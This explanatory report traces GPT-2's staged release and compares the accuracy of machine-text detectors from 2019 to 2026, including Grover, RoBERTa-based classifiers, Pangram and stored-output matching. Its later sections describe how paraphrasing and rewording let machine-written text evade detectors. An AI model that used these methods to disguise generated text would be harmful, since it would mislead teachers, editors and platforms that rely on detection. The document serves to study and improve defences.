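| February | 124 million parameters | None beyond the small model itself |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A research partnership on detection |
| November | 1.5 billion | The full model and a much stronger detector |

In August OpenAI named four institutions that were studying both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased one. Cornell was studying how easily people believe machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre examined how extremists might use GPT-2, and the University of Oregon built tests for bias. Only the University of Texas at Austin was working on detection. It was to test detectors on retrained versions of GPT-2 and find out whether a detector for one model works on another. The final version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues, published in November,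 included results from Cornell and Middlebury but none from Texas.

Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model. The scores also suggest that the public already had most of the capability OpenAI was worried about when the 774-million-parameter model came out in August.

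Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology. Detectors were not accurate on this text, but their results could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating it with a model.

### How OpenAI's detectors worked

GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the user's software then picks one. How it picks greatly affects how easily the text can be detected. Plain sampling can pick any word, in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling picks from only the most likely words, often the top 40. Nucleus sampling picks from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%, so the set is smaller when the next word is easier to predict.

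The simple detector from May looked only at how often single words and pairs of words occurred. Solaiman and colleagues report that its accuracy on plain samples was 88% for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. On top-40 samples, the figures were 97% and 93%. Top-40 sampling cuts out unlikely words, which makes text more coherent but also makes its vocabulary more repetitive, and word counts can detect that repetition.

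OpenAI built the November detector from RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook researchers had published in July. RoBERTa learned by filling in missing words and is not designed to write text. OpenAI retrained it to tell the full GPT-2's output from WebText, the web pages GPT-2 had trained on. In a test on 5,000 passages of each kind, each a few hundred words long, the detector classified about 95% correctly.

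Three things changed that figure:

- **Model size.** Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to recognise, and OpenAI expected the trend to continue with future models.
- **Sampling.** Nucleus samples were the hardest to recognise, but a detector that had trained on them also did well on the other kinds. The published version trained on a mixture of plain and nucleus samples, according to the documentation of OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*.
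- **Length.** Accuracy passed 90% only once a passage reached about 70 words, which is longer than most social media posts. Training on passages of varying length helped with the short ones.

Detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's text did worse on text from larger ones. Staged release gives the public the small models first, so detectors trained on the versions people could download were less effective on the full GPT-2. The samples that OpenAI published in May partly solved this problem, because they included text from the models it was still withholding.

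The May samples were only a partial solution. They were generated with and without top-k truncation but not with nucleus sampling, whose output turned out to be both the hardest to detect and the most useful for training detectors. A fixed set of samples also couldn't show what GPT-2 would write after an attacker retrained it. Solaiman and colleagues tested a detector that used GPT-2 to calculate how probable a passage was. It was 83% to 85% accurate on text generated with top-40 truncation, but its accuracy fell to 76% when they retrained the generator on Amazon reviews without changing the detector.

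### Why 95% was not enough

OpenAI said that 95% accuracy was too low for people to rely on the detector alone. It wanted them to combine the detector with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as which account posted a text and when.

Suppose the detector correctly classifies 95% of machine-made texts and 95% of human ones, and 1 in 100 texts on a website is machine-made. Out of 10,000 texts, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-made ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Of the 590 flagged texts, 95, or about 16%, are machine-made. A site that deleted every flagged text would mostly be deleting writing by people.

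In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of text. On the same website, about 91% of the texts flagged by a 99.9% accurate detector would be machine-made, rising to 99% with a 99.99% accurate one. An accuracy of 95% meant 50 times as many errors as even the lower figure allowed. Nine months of work had not produced a detector that a platform could safely leave to run by itself.

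### What Grover added

OpenAI had access to the full GPT-2, but most defenders didn't. "Defending Against Neural Fake News," the May 2019 paper that introduced the fake-news generator Grover, tested how much this difference in access mattered.

Grover had the same architecture as GPT-2 and came in three similar sizes, but Zellers and colleagues trained it only on news. Given some of an article's website, date, authors, headline and body, it writes the rest, so a propagandist could supply a headline and a newspaper's web address and get an article in that newspaper's style. Readers rated human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewrites of it 2.42.

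To turn Grover into a detector, the team added a component that labelled each article as human-written or machine-written, then trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind. They trained other language models the same way, including GPT-2, BERT (a Google model that preceded RoBERTa) and fastText, a simple program that works from short sequences of words. They then tested all the detectors on new articles, half of them human-written.

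| Detector and its size | Accuracy on text from the 124-million Grover | 355-million Grover | 1.5-billion Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
| Grover, 355 million | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| BERT, 340 million | 93.7% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| fastText, 11 million | 70.0% | 65.4% | 63.8% |

Zellers and colleagues summarise the result as 92% accuracy for Grover against 73% for the best existing detectors, although the best of the other detectors reaches only 70% in their full results. They based their case for releasing strong generators on this result.

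The comparison somewhat favors Grover, because the largest Grover was more than four times the size of any rival. On the largest generator's text, the 355-million-parameter Grover beat a GPT-2 of the same size by about nine percentage points, and the largest Grover did another 12 points better. More than half of the advantage therefore came from using a bigger detector, and the rest from using one that matched the generator.

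Zellers and colleagues had a plausible explanation for the matching. They mostly used nucleus sampling, so Grover never picked a word from the least likely few per cent of its list, whereas human writers occasionally do. If the cut-off is 96%, a human passage of 20 words has about a 44% chance of containing no such word, which makes short texts hard to judge. For 100 words the chance is under 2%, so a long passage without a single unlikely word is suspicious. But a detector can only notice this if it can tell which words were unlikely for the generator, and a copy of the generator is the best guide to that.

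OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of equal size did, even though RoBERTa reads a passage in both directions and GPT-2 only from left to right. The amount of training material may explain the disagreement. OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of samples, while the Grover team limited itself to 5,000 because it assumed a platform would catch few articles from any one propagandist. When the team used more examples, Grover's accuracy rose to 98%. A matching generator seems most useful to defenders who have few samples.

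The Grover team also tested detectors that had few samples from the model they were meant to detect. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover was barely better than guessing. Adding thousands of articles from the next smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%, while with 5,000 articles from the largest Grover, accuracy reached 92%. A smaller public version therefore gives defenders some help in preparing for a larger one, but less than thousands of samples from the larger model would.

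The experiments support giving defenders plenty of samples and a strong generator, but they don't show that defenders need the particular model a developer is withholding. A Grover detector trained only on Grover's own articles recognised news written by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, months before OpenAI released that model.

### The people who rebuilt GPT-2

Other people began copying GPT-2 within weeks. Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) how he trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version mostly during April and May. It took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, on top of free computing from a Google research programme. He had never used this type of model before. He announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

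Leahy then changed his mind, and OpenAI helped him test his model, which turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 109, against less than 9 for GPT-2. Leahy wrote in his *Addendum* that he doubted it was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He had assumed that a model of the same size, trained on similar hardware, would perform equally well. If attackers have a model with as many parameters as the original, that is weak evidence that theirs is as capable.

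Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded in August. They had no experience with language models either, but they could adapt Grover's published code, and the same Google programme gave them computing worth about $50,000. They collected their own training data by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported perplexity similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and they published the weights for anyone to download. When OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model earlier that month, it noted that nobody had yet published a full-sized one.

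This ended the head start after about six months, more than two months before OpenAI released its own model. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, and that they had shown it wasn't. They also thought publishing would help defenders, citing Grover. In 2023 people were still downloading their training data, OpenWebText, close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*.

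Copying GPT-2 was cheap, but the $50,000 cost and the skill required would still have put off an ordinary spammer. Two students removed that obstacle by giving their copy away. OpenAI had persuaded several other groups that could build such a model not to publish it, but this approach stopped working when one group disagreed.

### No wave of misuse

Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2. They found some discussion, which seemed to follow the press coverage in February and had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning and no sign that they had the means to carry out their plans. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

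GPT-2 probably wasn't very useful to propagandists, which explains the lack of observed misuse better than the delay does. By OpenAI's own account, it took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. From late August, anyone could download both the 774-million-parameter model, which readers found nearly as credible as the full one, and the Brown students' copy. If withholding the full model had prevented misuse, some should have appeared that autumn. OpenAI saw none, though two months is a short time and careful propagandists would try not to be noticed.

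### The delay and the weights

OpenAI used some of what it learned during the delay. Cornell's credibility scores informed the decision to publish, and the Middlebury study identified a specific danger in retraining. Both depended on giving researchers a model that the public didn't have. OpenAI also set an example that a few others followed for a while. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for instance, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator that summer, pointing out that the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover were the same size.

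The delay helped detection less. The most useful thing OpenAI gave outside defenders before November was the collection of samples, and it could have published samples in February. Salesforce AI Research's *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* describes a detector trained on 250,000 human documents and 250,000 GPT-2 samples. The detector worked relatively well on text from Salesforce's own model, CTRL.

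The delay let OpenAI build its detector on RoBERTa, which did not exist in February. But OpenAI published the detector together with the full model, so platforms had no time to install it first. The detector also came out more than two months after the Brown students' copy of the model. OpenAI's November announcement lists research findings and tools but doesn't mention any platform that had deployed a detector.

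OpenAI said it released the final weights partly "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT-2 models". With the weights, any researcher could generate unlimited text with any sampling method, retrain the model as an attacker might, and see which detectors failed. Releasing them in May instead of November would presumably have let this work start sooner. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

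He was right that withholding the model had this drawback, but he probably overstated it. Grover appeared in May, and in June other researchers published GLTR, a tool that helps readers spot machine writing by highlighting how predictable each word is. Neither team had to wait for the full GPT-2. The weights also helped both attackers and defenders, as did the detector, which OpenAI admitted adversaries could use to practise evading detection.

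By the autumn, the capability OpenAI was withholding was no longer unique. OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, but said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a test case of a full staged release. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 remarks quoted by The Decoder that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

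## Whether detectors work on newer and larger generators

Nakajima and Mizuno tested OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 on scientific abstracts that 23 models from 2023 to 2026 had rewritten. It missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model. Poor results are unsurprising for a seven-year-old detector, so the failure alone is weak evidence about release delays. The value of a delay depends more on how soon a good detector goes out of date and how quickly its makers can update it. If they can do so within weeks of getting samples, a delay of many months adds little.

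### How detectors work

Most detectors are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Ren and colleagues describe the usual method. Developers collect human writing from before 2022, when few people wrote with language models, and ask a model to rewrite each text while keeping its information. The classifier gives each text a score, and training adjusts the classifier whenever a human text scores too high or a machine text too low. After training, the developers run it on human texts it hasn't seen and set the threshold so that it wrongly flags, say, 1% of them. The company behind Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, trained it on millions of texts from dozens of subject areas.

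A classifier trained this way learns whatever separates its human examples from its machine examples, which may not be something all machine writing has in common. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, examined a classifier that judged texts by 30 measurable features and found that it relied most on the number of paragraphs. The machine texts it caught typically had one paragraph, though their average was five. The machine texts it missed averaged 13, and the human texts it cleared typically had 17. A new model that broke its answers into more paragraphs would get past this detector more often, even if its writing were otherwise no more like a person's.

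The other main kind of detector tests how predictable a text is to a language model, and needs no labelled examples. A reference model such as GPT-2 reads the text word by word. At each step it works out how probable the next word was, given the words before it. *Perplexity* combines these probabilities over all T words of the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(word | the words before it))

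Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a reference model. If the model gives three words in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely words. Language models favour likely words, so their writing tends to have a low perplexity. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of answers to the same questions by people and by ChatGPT. The median was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's, and flagging the texts with lower perplexity as machine-written gave an AUROC of 0.91.

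DetectGPT refines this test by making small changes to a text and checking whether they lower its probability, because a model's own writing tends to be close to the most probable wording. Other refinements measure how much the perplexity varies between sentences, since it varies more in human writing.

All of these tests rely on a statistical difference between machine and human writing, so they fail when a new generator's text no longer shows that difference. *Relational Over-Regularization* (Park and Kim, 2026) reports that a simple predictability test was between 52% and 56% accurate on text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, barely better than guessing. The same test reached only 61% on text from older models, so the newness of the generators explains only part of the failure.

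### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on the texts from two 2025 detection competitions, PAN and COLING. The PAN collection has about 24,000 essays, news articles and stories, with machine-written texts from GPT-4o and other models. COLING has more than 600,000 texts on a wider range of subjects and from more generators. The researchers then tested the best classifier trained on each collection on texts from three models that came out later.

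| Generator | Texts tested | Missed by the PAN classifier | Missed by the COLING classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

The COLING classifier looks much better on GPT-5.2, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize machine text, because a detector that flags most texts will miss few machine-written ones. In a separate test on COLING's own texts, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones. The PAN classifier's results are more informative because it wrongly flagged only 6% of the human texts in its own collection. It caught almost all of the DeepSeek and Gemini texts but missed nearly a quarter of those from GPT-5.2, a difference that an average over the new models would hide.

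Park and Kim looked for a signal that varies less between generators than word choice does. They measured how similar each sentence is to the next. In text from older models, this similarity jumps near paragraph breaks, where the models often restate the topic. A detector built on these jumps was 97% accurate on older generators. Without retraining, it was 89% accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 69% on GPT-5. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of human texts in this test, so nearly all its errors were AI texts it failed to flag. It missed 62% of GPT-5's texts.

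The detector failed on GPT-5 because it looked for writing in which the similarity between sentences varied more than in human writing. This pattern had held across many generators, and in Gemini's writing the similarity varied about twice as much as in human writing. In GPT-5's writing, however, it varied less than in human writing. Lowering the threshold would not have solved this, because the detector would have started flagging human writing as well. Adding GPT-5's texts to the training material only partly helped.

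GPT-5 was also difficult for detectors in a better-controlled experiment. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) had seven OpenAI models answer the same two essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. He trained a separate detector for each model, using 300 of that model's essays and 100 human ones. The detectors were classifiers trained on perplexity measurements, so they combined both approaches.

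Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 or o3-mini worked well on essays from the other four, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. A detector trained on either GPT-5 or o4-mini worked on the other but did poorly on these five models, and the five models' detectors did poorly on GPT-5 and o4-mini. A detector trained on essays from all seven models worked very well on each of them.

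Nakajima and Mizuno found the same problem in scientific writing, where a detector trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites. Three groups using different detectors and different kinds of text have now found that detectors built for earlier models performed poorly on GPT-5, so the failure is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment.

### Newness, size and subject matter

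Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest that more human-like writing does not explain why newer models are harder to detect. They kept the subject matter and instructions the same and compared successive models from each company. A detector trained on GPT-4 and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards. But detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If newer models were simply better at imitating people, a detector that could recognise GPT-5.6 should have recognised GPT-4 easily.

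Different generations of models seem to have different writing patterns, and a detector learns the patterns of the models it was trained on. Across all pairs of models, the rank correlation between the difference in vocabulary and the detection rate was −0.85, where −1 would mean a bigger difference always went with worse detection. The correlation remained after Nakajima and Mizuno controlled for the time between releases, so a detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8.

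Detectors trained on one company's model sometimes also worked on another's. One trained on a late 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3. So samples from a withheld model may help defenders against rival models of the same generation, though nobody can know whether they will until the rival's model appears.

A model's size matters less for detection than the experience with GPT-2 suggested. Baidya and colleagues trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on five open models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. Text from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was the hardest to recognise, while text from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the most consistently easy.

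Those two models differ in much more than size, so two versions of Qwen2.5 make a fairer comparison. One detector's AUROC fell by 0.05 on the 1.5-billion-parameter version and by 0.03 on the 7-billion-parameter one. Another detector's AUROC fell by 0.085 and 0.080, respectively. The smaller model was slightly harder to recognise, but with 200 answers from each model, such small differences may be due to chance.

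Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, included three larger sizes of Qwen, up to 72 billion parameters. The clearest failure they report between models came when detectors trained on text from one family, Qwen, were tested on text from another, Llama. These studies don't settle whether size makes the most advanced commercial models harder to detect, because developers generally keep those models' sizes secret. GPT-5 may be hard to recognise because of its size, its training or something else, and we cannot tell which from these studies.

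Changing the subject matter can lower a detector's accuracy more than changing the model that generates the text. When Xia and colleagues trained detectors on scientific abstracts and tested them on news articles by the same generator, accuracy fell as low as 57%. Changing the generator's instructions had a smaller effect. In the worst case, where the prompt included three human-written examples, accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%.

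Baidya and colleagues found the same contrast. Their best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on all five unfamiliar generators when the questions came from the collection it had trained on. Another detector's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 on a second collection, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing of an unfamiliar kind. On BBC news articles, Park and Kim's detector wrongly flagged 25% of the human texts, up from 1.6% in their main test. Journalists, like language models, restate their topic in a regular pattern, which the detector treated as a sign of machine writing. In two of three tests on texts of under 500 characters, it wrongly flagged 64% and 71% of the human texts.

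When Pudasaini and colleagues moved a classifier from PAN to COLING, its combined score for precision and recall fell from 97 to 67 out of 100. The subjects, text lengths and generators all differed between the two, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Their tests on new generators (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Gemini) have a similar weakness because they didn't include a matching set of texts from the old generators.

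During a release delay, defenders can prepare a detector for a new subject without access to the withheld model. A newspaper that wants to screen opinion pieces can collect its own old articles, have current models rewrite them and train a detector on the result. Defenders need samples from the new model only to prepare for its particular writing habits.

### Commercial detectors

Researchers leave a detector unchanged to test how well it works on new models, but a company that sells one can keep retraining it. Early detectors performed poorly, and OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy. Commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 independent comparison by Jabarian and Imas in which Pangram had the lowest error rates of three leading products. Pangram claims 99% accuracy, and independent estimates are close to that.

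Pangram's false positive rate is especially low. When Nakajima and Mizuno tested it on 5,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, it wrongly flagged one. Institutions have begun to act on its results. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen the submissions to one of its tracks and rejected 178 of them, more than 18%, without review.

But Pangram has also missed much of the text from new models. In March 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully or partly machine-made, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram did much better after an update in May. Nakajima and Mizuno later found that Pangram missed most of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, which had also evaded their own detectors.

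The problem persisted into the autumn. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detection in mathematical and scientific writing, tested the newer Pangram 4 on passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram labelled at most a quarter of the passages as machine-made or mixed, and only 11% of the proofs by GPT-6 Astra. Mathematical proofs are an unusual kind of text, so the detector may well do better on the new models' ordinary prose.

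The good audits and the bad results are compatible because an audit measures how a detector does on the models that exist at the time, and the failures come when a new generation arrives. Pangram's errors were also mostly the less harmful kind, since it missed machine text but hardly ever mislabeled human writing. A university that can tolerate missing some machine-written essays may reasonably keep using it, but a platform that needs to stop a propaganda campaign in the week after a model's release can't rely on it.

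Another option is to ask a general-purpose model who wrote a text. Hao warns that this is highly unreliable, and Baidya and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini reached an AUROC of at most 0.91, against more than 0.99 for the best trained classifiers. More recent models seem to be better at it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged 200 stories newer than their training data. They did about as well as on older fiction, so they weren't just remembering stories. But the same two models generated the AI prose in this test, so it isn't yet known whether they could recognise the writing of a later generation.

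### How quickly a detector can catch up

Training a detector takes very little time. Ren and colleagues trained theirs in about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

The number of samples needed depends on the detector and on how much its users expect of it:

- *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) used simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a text. They came close to their best performance with 10 to 100 labelled examples, when tested on the kind of text they had trained on.
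- Hao's detectors needed 300 machine-written essays each.
- *SnapJudge* added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra to its training material, and its detection rate on that model's proofs rose from 27% to 65%. With 881 passages by Claude Opus 5.5, the rate rose from 43% to 59%. It flagged none of the human passages before or after.
- Nakajima and Mizuno trained each detector on about 3,000 rewrites by the model it was meant to recognise. The median detection rate was 99.9%, with 1% false positives.

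A few hundred samples can restore much of a detector's lost performance, and a few thousand can restore nearly all of it, at least for one kind of text. Anyone with access to a public model can generate that many abstracts within about a day.

There is less evidence on images, but it is similar. *Fleet* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images that adapted to five unfamiliar generators in turn, using only a few samples from each. Its accuracy on the original test images fell only from 99.98% to 99.78%. On GPT-4o images, it was 88% accurate just after adapting to that model and 91% after adapting to the remaining generators. The experiment was preliminary and did not cover audio or video.

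Learning to recognise the new model is only part of the job, because people go on using the old ones. Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 models at once. They first ran 23 separate detectors side by side and flagged an abstract if any of them objected. This caught nearly everything, including 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but the false positives added up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is:

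1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 21%

The mistakes partly overlapped, so the actual figure was 12%. That is still one honest author in eight.

They also trained a single detector on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 models. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it had trained on some of them. As a compromise, they applied a stricter shared threshold to the 23 detectors, which still missed about one in six. Hao's combined detector did not have this problem, but it covered only seven models from one company and two essay questions. Keeping up with every model in use is therefore harder than the 20 minutes of training suggests.

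Detector makers are also short of recent text known to be human-written. Ren and colleagues used abstracts from 2010 to calibrate a method that estimates how much of a set of texts is machine-made. Scientists' style had changed by 2020, so the method attributed 15% of the sentences in that year's abstracts to language models, when the true share must have been close to zero. Any text from after 2022 might be partly machine-made, so detector makers may have to pay people to write new examples under supervision. Withholding a model for a few months does not reduce this shortage.

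Updating a commercial detector for a new generator seems to take weeks or months. Pangram took about two months, from March to May, to recover its performance on GPT-5.4. That is only one case, and the company may have had other reasons for the timing of its update. Most of the time probably goes into collecting samples on many subjects, checking for new false positives and testing the updated detector before customers use it.

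### What a delay can save

Detector makers can easily get samples once a model is public, so a delay can at most eliminate the wait between the model's release and the arrival of a retrained detector. If retraining takes two months and the makers get samples on the first day of the delay, a two-month delay lets them finish by release day, and a six-month delay gives the public no better protection from that model.

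The two months before the update can still matter. Suppose journals receive 10,000 machine-written abstracts a month and everyone submitting them switches to the new model on release. Before its update, Pangram caught 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts, compared with 96% of ordinary machine text in the same study. At those rates, a detector not yet updated for the new model would miss 6,200 more abstracts a month than an updated one, or 12,400 over the two months. In practice, people would switch gradually, so the number would be smaller.

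A developer could prevent most of this without delaying the release. Companies usually test a finished model for weeks before they release it, and they could send samples of its text to detector makers during that time. The detector makers should choose the prompts, even if the developer runs them, because the prompt affects how easily a detector recognises the text.

A developer can't supply samples of its rivals' models, so detector makers have to be able to retrain quickly after a release anyway. Once they can, a delay helps them even less. If retraining took a week, they would need samples only a week before release.

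Some defences don't depend on how the generator writes, so they avoid this problem. Hao recommends that test providers record the process of writing an essay. People composing an essay pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise, which leaves a very different record from pasting in or copying out a finished text. This works in a supervised exam whichever model wrote the text, and a test provider can introduce it at any time. It is much less practical for newspapers and social media platforms, which usually receive only the finished text.

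Early access to a new model would help test providers use another of Hao's methods, which applies when the essay questions are fixed. The provider has the model answer each question about 200 times, then looks for candidates whose essays overlap with those answers. With early access, a provider could have the answers ready on the day of release. Without it, generating them would probably take only a few days after the release, because each question needs only a few hundred essays.

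## Whether detection survives paraphrasing

Retraining a detector on a new model teaches it to recognise that model's unedited output, but someone who wants to hide the text's origin can have a second program reword it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* describes a test of OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector on text from GPT-2, the model it was built to recognise. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught all of the original passages and about 92% of them after a small language model had reworded them. DetectGPT, which looks for highly probable wording, did much worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.965 to 0.598, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

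### Why rewording weakens a detector

Most detectors rely on word choice and sentence structure, and rewording changes both while keeping the meaning. Suppose a detector has learned that a model overuses "furthermore" and "underscored", as in "Furthermore, the committee underscored the importance of timely action". If another program rewrites that sentence as "The committee also wanted people to act quickly", both words are gone, and knowing which model wrote the original no longer helps.

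A paraphrased sentence may still sound machine-written, but in the style of the machine that reworded it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tried to use this as a defence by paraphrasing every text, human or machine, before scoring it, so that attackers couldn't control the wording the detector saw. Detection got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases mostly reflected the paraphraser's own style.

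Detection also depends on who wrote the original. *PADBen* (2025), a test of 11 detectors, found that machine text remained detectable after repeated rewording, with an AUROC of 0.909 for a detector called RADAR. When a machine had reworded human text, AUROCs were only 0.526 to 0.748. Whether these lower scores are a failure depends on the user, since a journal that lets authors polish their English with AI may not want to flag such text.

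Rewording can hide machine text from detectors even when nobody means to deceive. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten texts, cites an experiment in which ChatGPT answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased. Detectors that were almost perfect on the original answers lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy on the reworded versions.

### The 2023 experiment

The best-known study of the problem is Krishna, Song and colleagues' *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They built an 11-billion-parameter model that could rephrase whole paragraphs, and used it to reword passages of about 300 tokens (word fragments) from three language models, only once each. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

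The heaviest rewording of GPT-2's text cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. The rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2% for GPTZero, a commercial detector, and from 21.6% to 14.8% for the classifier that OpenAI later withdrew. By an automated measure, 94% of the reworded passages were closer in meaning to the originals than two human translations of the same paragraph typically are to each other.

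The drop for DetectGPT is large, but the other two detectors already missed most of the text before anyone reworded it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewording can defeat a detector that relies on probable wording, but weaker evidence about the much better classifiers that companies sell today.

### Matching text against stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares content rather than style. The provider of a language model stores everything the model writes. When a teacher or editor submits a suspicious text, the provider searches its records for the output closest in content and flags the text if the match is close enough. Rewording preserves most of the content that the search relies on.

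In a test on two collections of 15 million stored outputs each, the search caught 97.3% of reworded passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia, at a false positive rate of 1%. With only a million outputs stored, it caught 98.3% and 90.0%. A larger collection is more likely to contain something similar to text the model didn't write, so the threshold for a match has to be stricter. ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month at the time, and only OpenAI could have tested the method on that scale.

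The method requires a lot from the provider:

- **Records.** It has to keep every output. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's would take up five terabytes a month, which is cheap to store.
- **A search service.** Somebody has to run it and decide who may use it. Every answer reveals a little about what other customers have asked the model to write, so Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users such as teachers.
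- **Enough text.** The search caught fewer than a quarter of reworded passages of 20 tokens and worked well only from about 50.

Each provider can search only its own records, so a teacher would have to ask all of them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can avoid the method, because no provider sees the output.

Repeated rewording also weakens the search. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* reports that it still caught nearly all passages after one round of rewording, but fewer than about 60% after five. Human raters judged that 70% of the repeatedly reworded passages preserved the content well. The same study also describes how the search could wrongly flag honest writers. If someone asks a chatbot to reword a student's essay, the provider stores a near-copy, and a later search would flag the student's original. A student could cause this by accident when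 asking a chatbot for help with a draft.

The European Union has considered requiring such records. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code to help companies meet legal duties that apply from August 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft required providers to log or fingerprint outputs "where necessary", but the final version makes this optional. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a fingerprint is a condensed description of a piece of content.

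Unlike a trained detector, stored-output matching works on a new model from the first day because it doesn't need to learn how the model writes. The developer has to build the search service before release but doesn't have to withhold a finished model while outsiders prepare.

### Rewording doesn't fool every detector

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million machine-written texts, using 11 kinds of alteration. It assumed that the attacker had one attempt and knew nothing about the detector. It used the same paraphrasing model as Krishna and colleagues, but the results were far more mixed. The table gives detection rates for six of the detectors at a false positive rate of 5%.

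| Detector | Original text | Reworded text | Some words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
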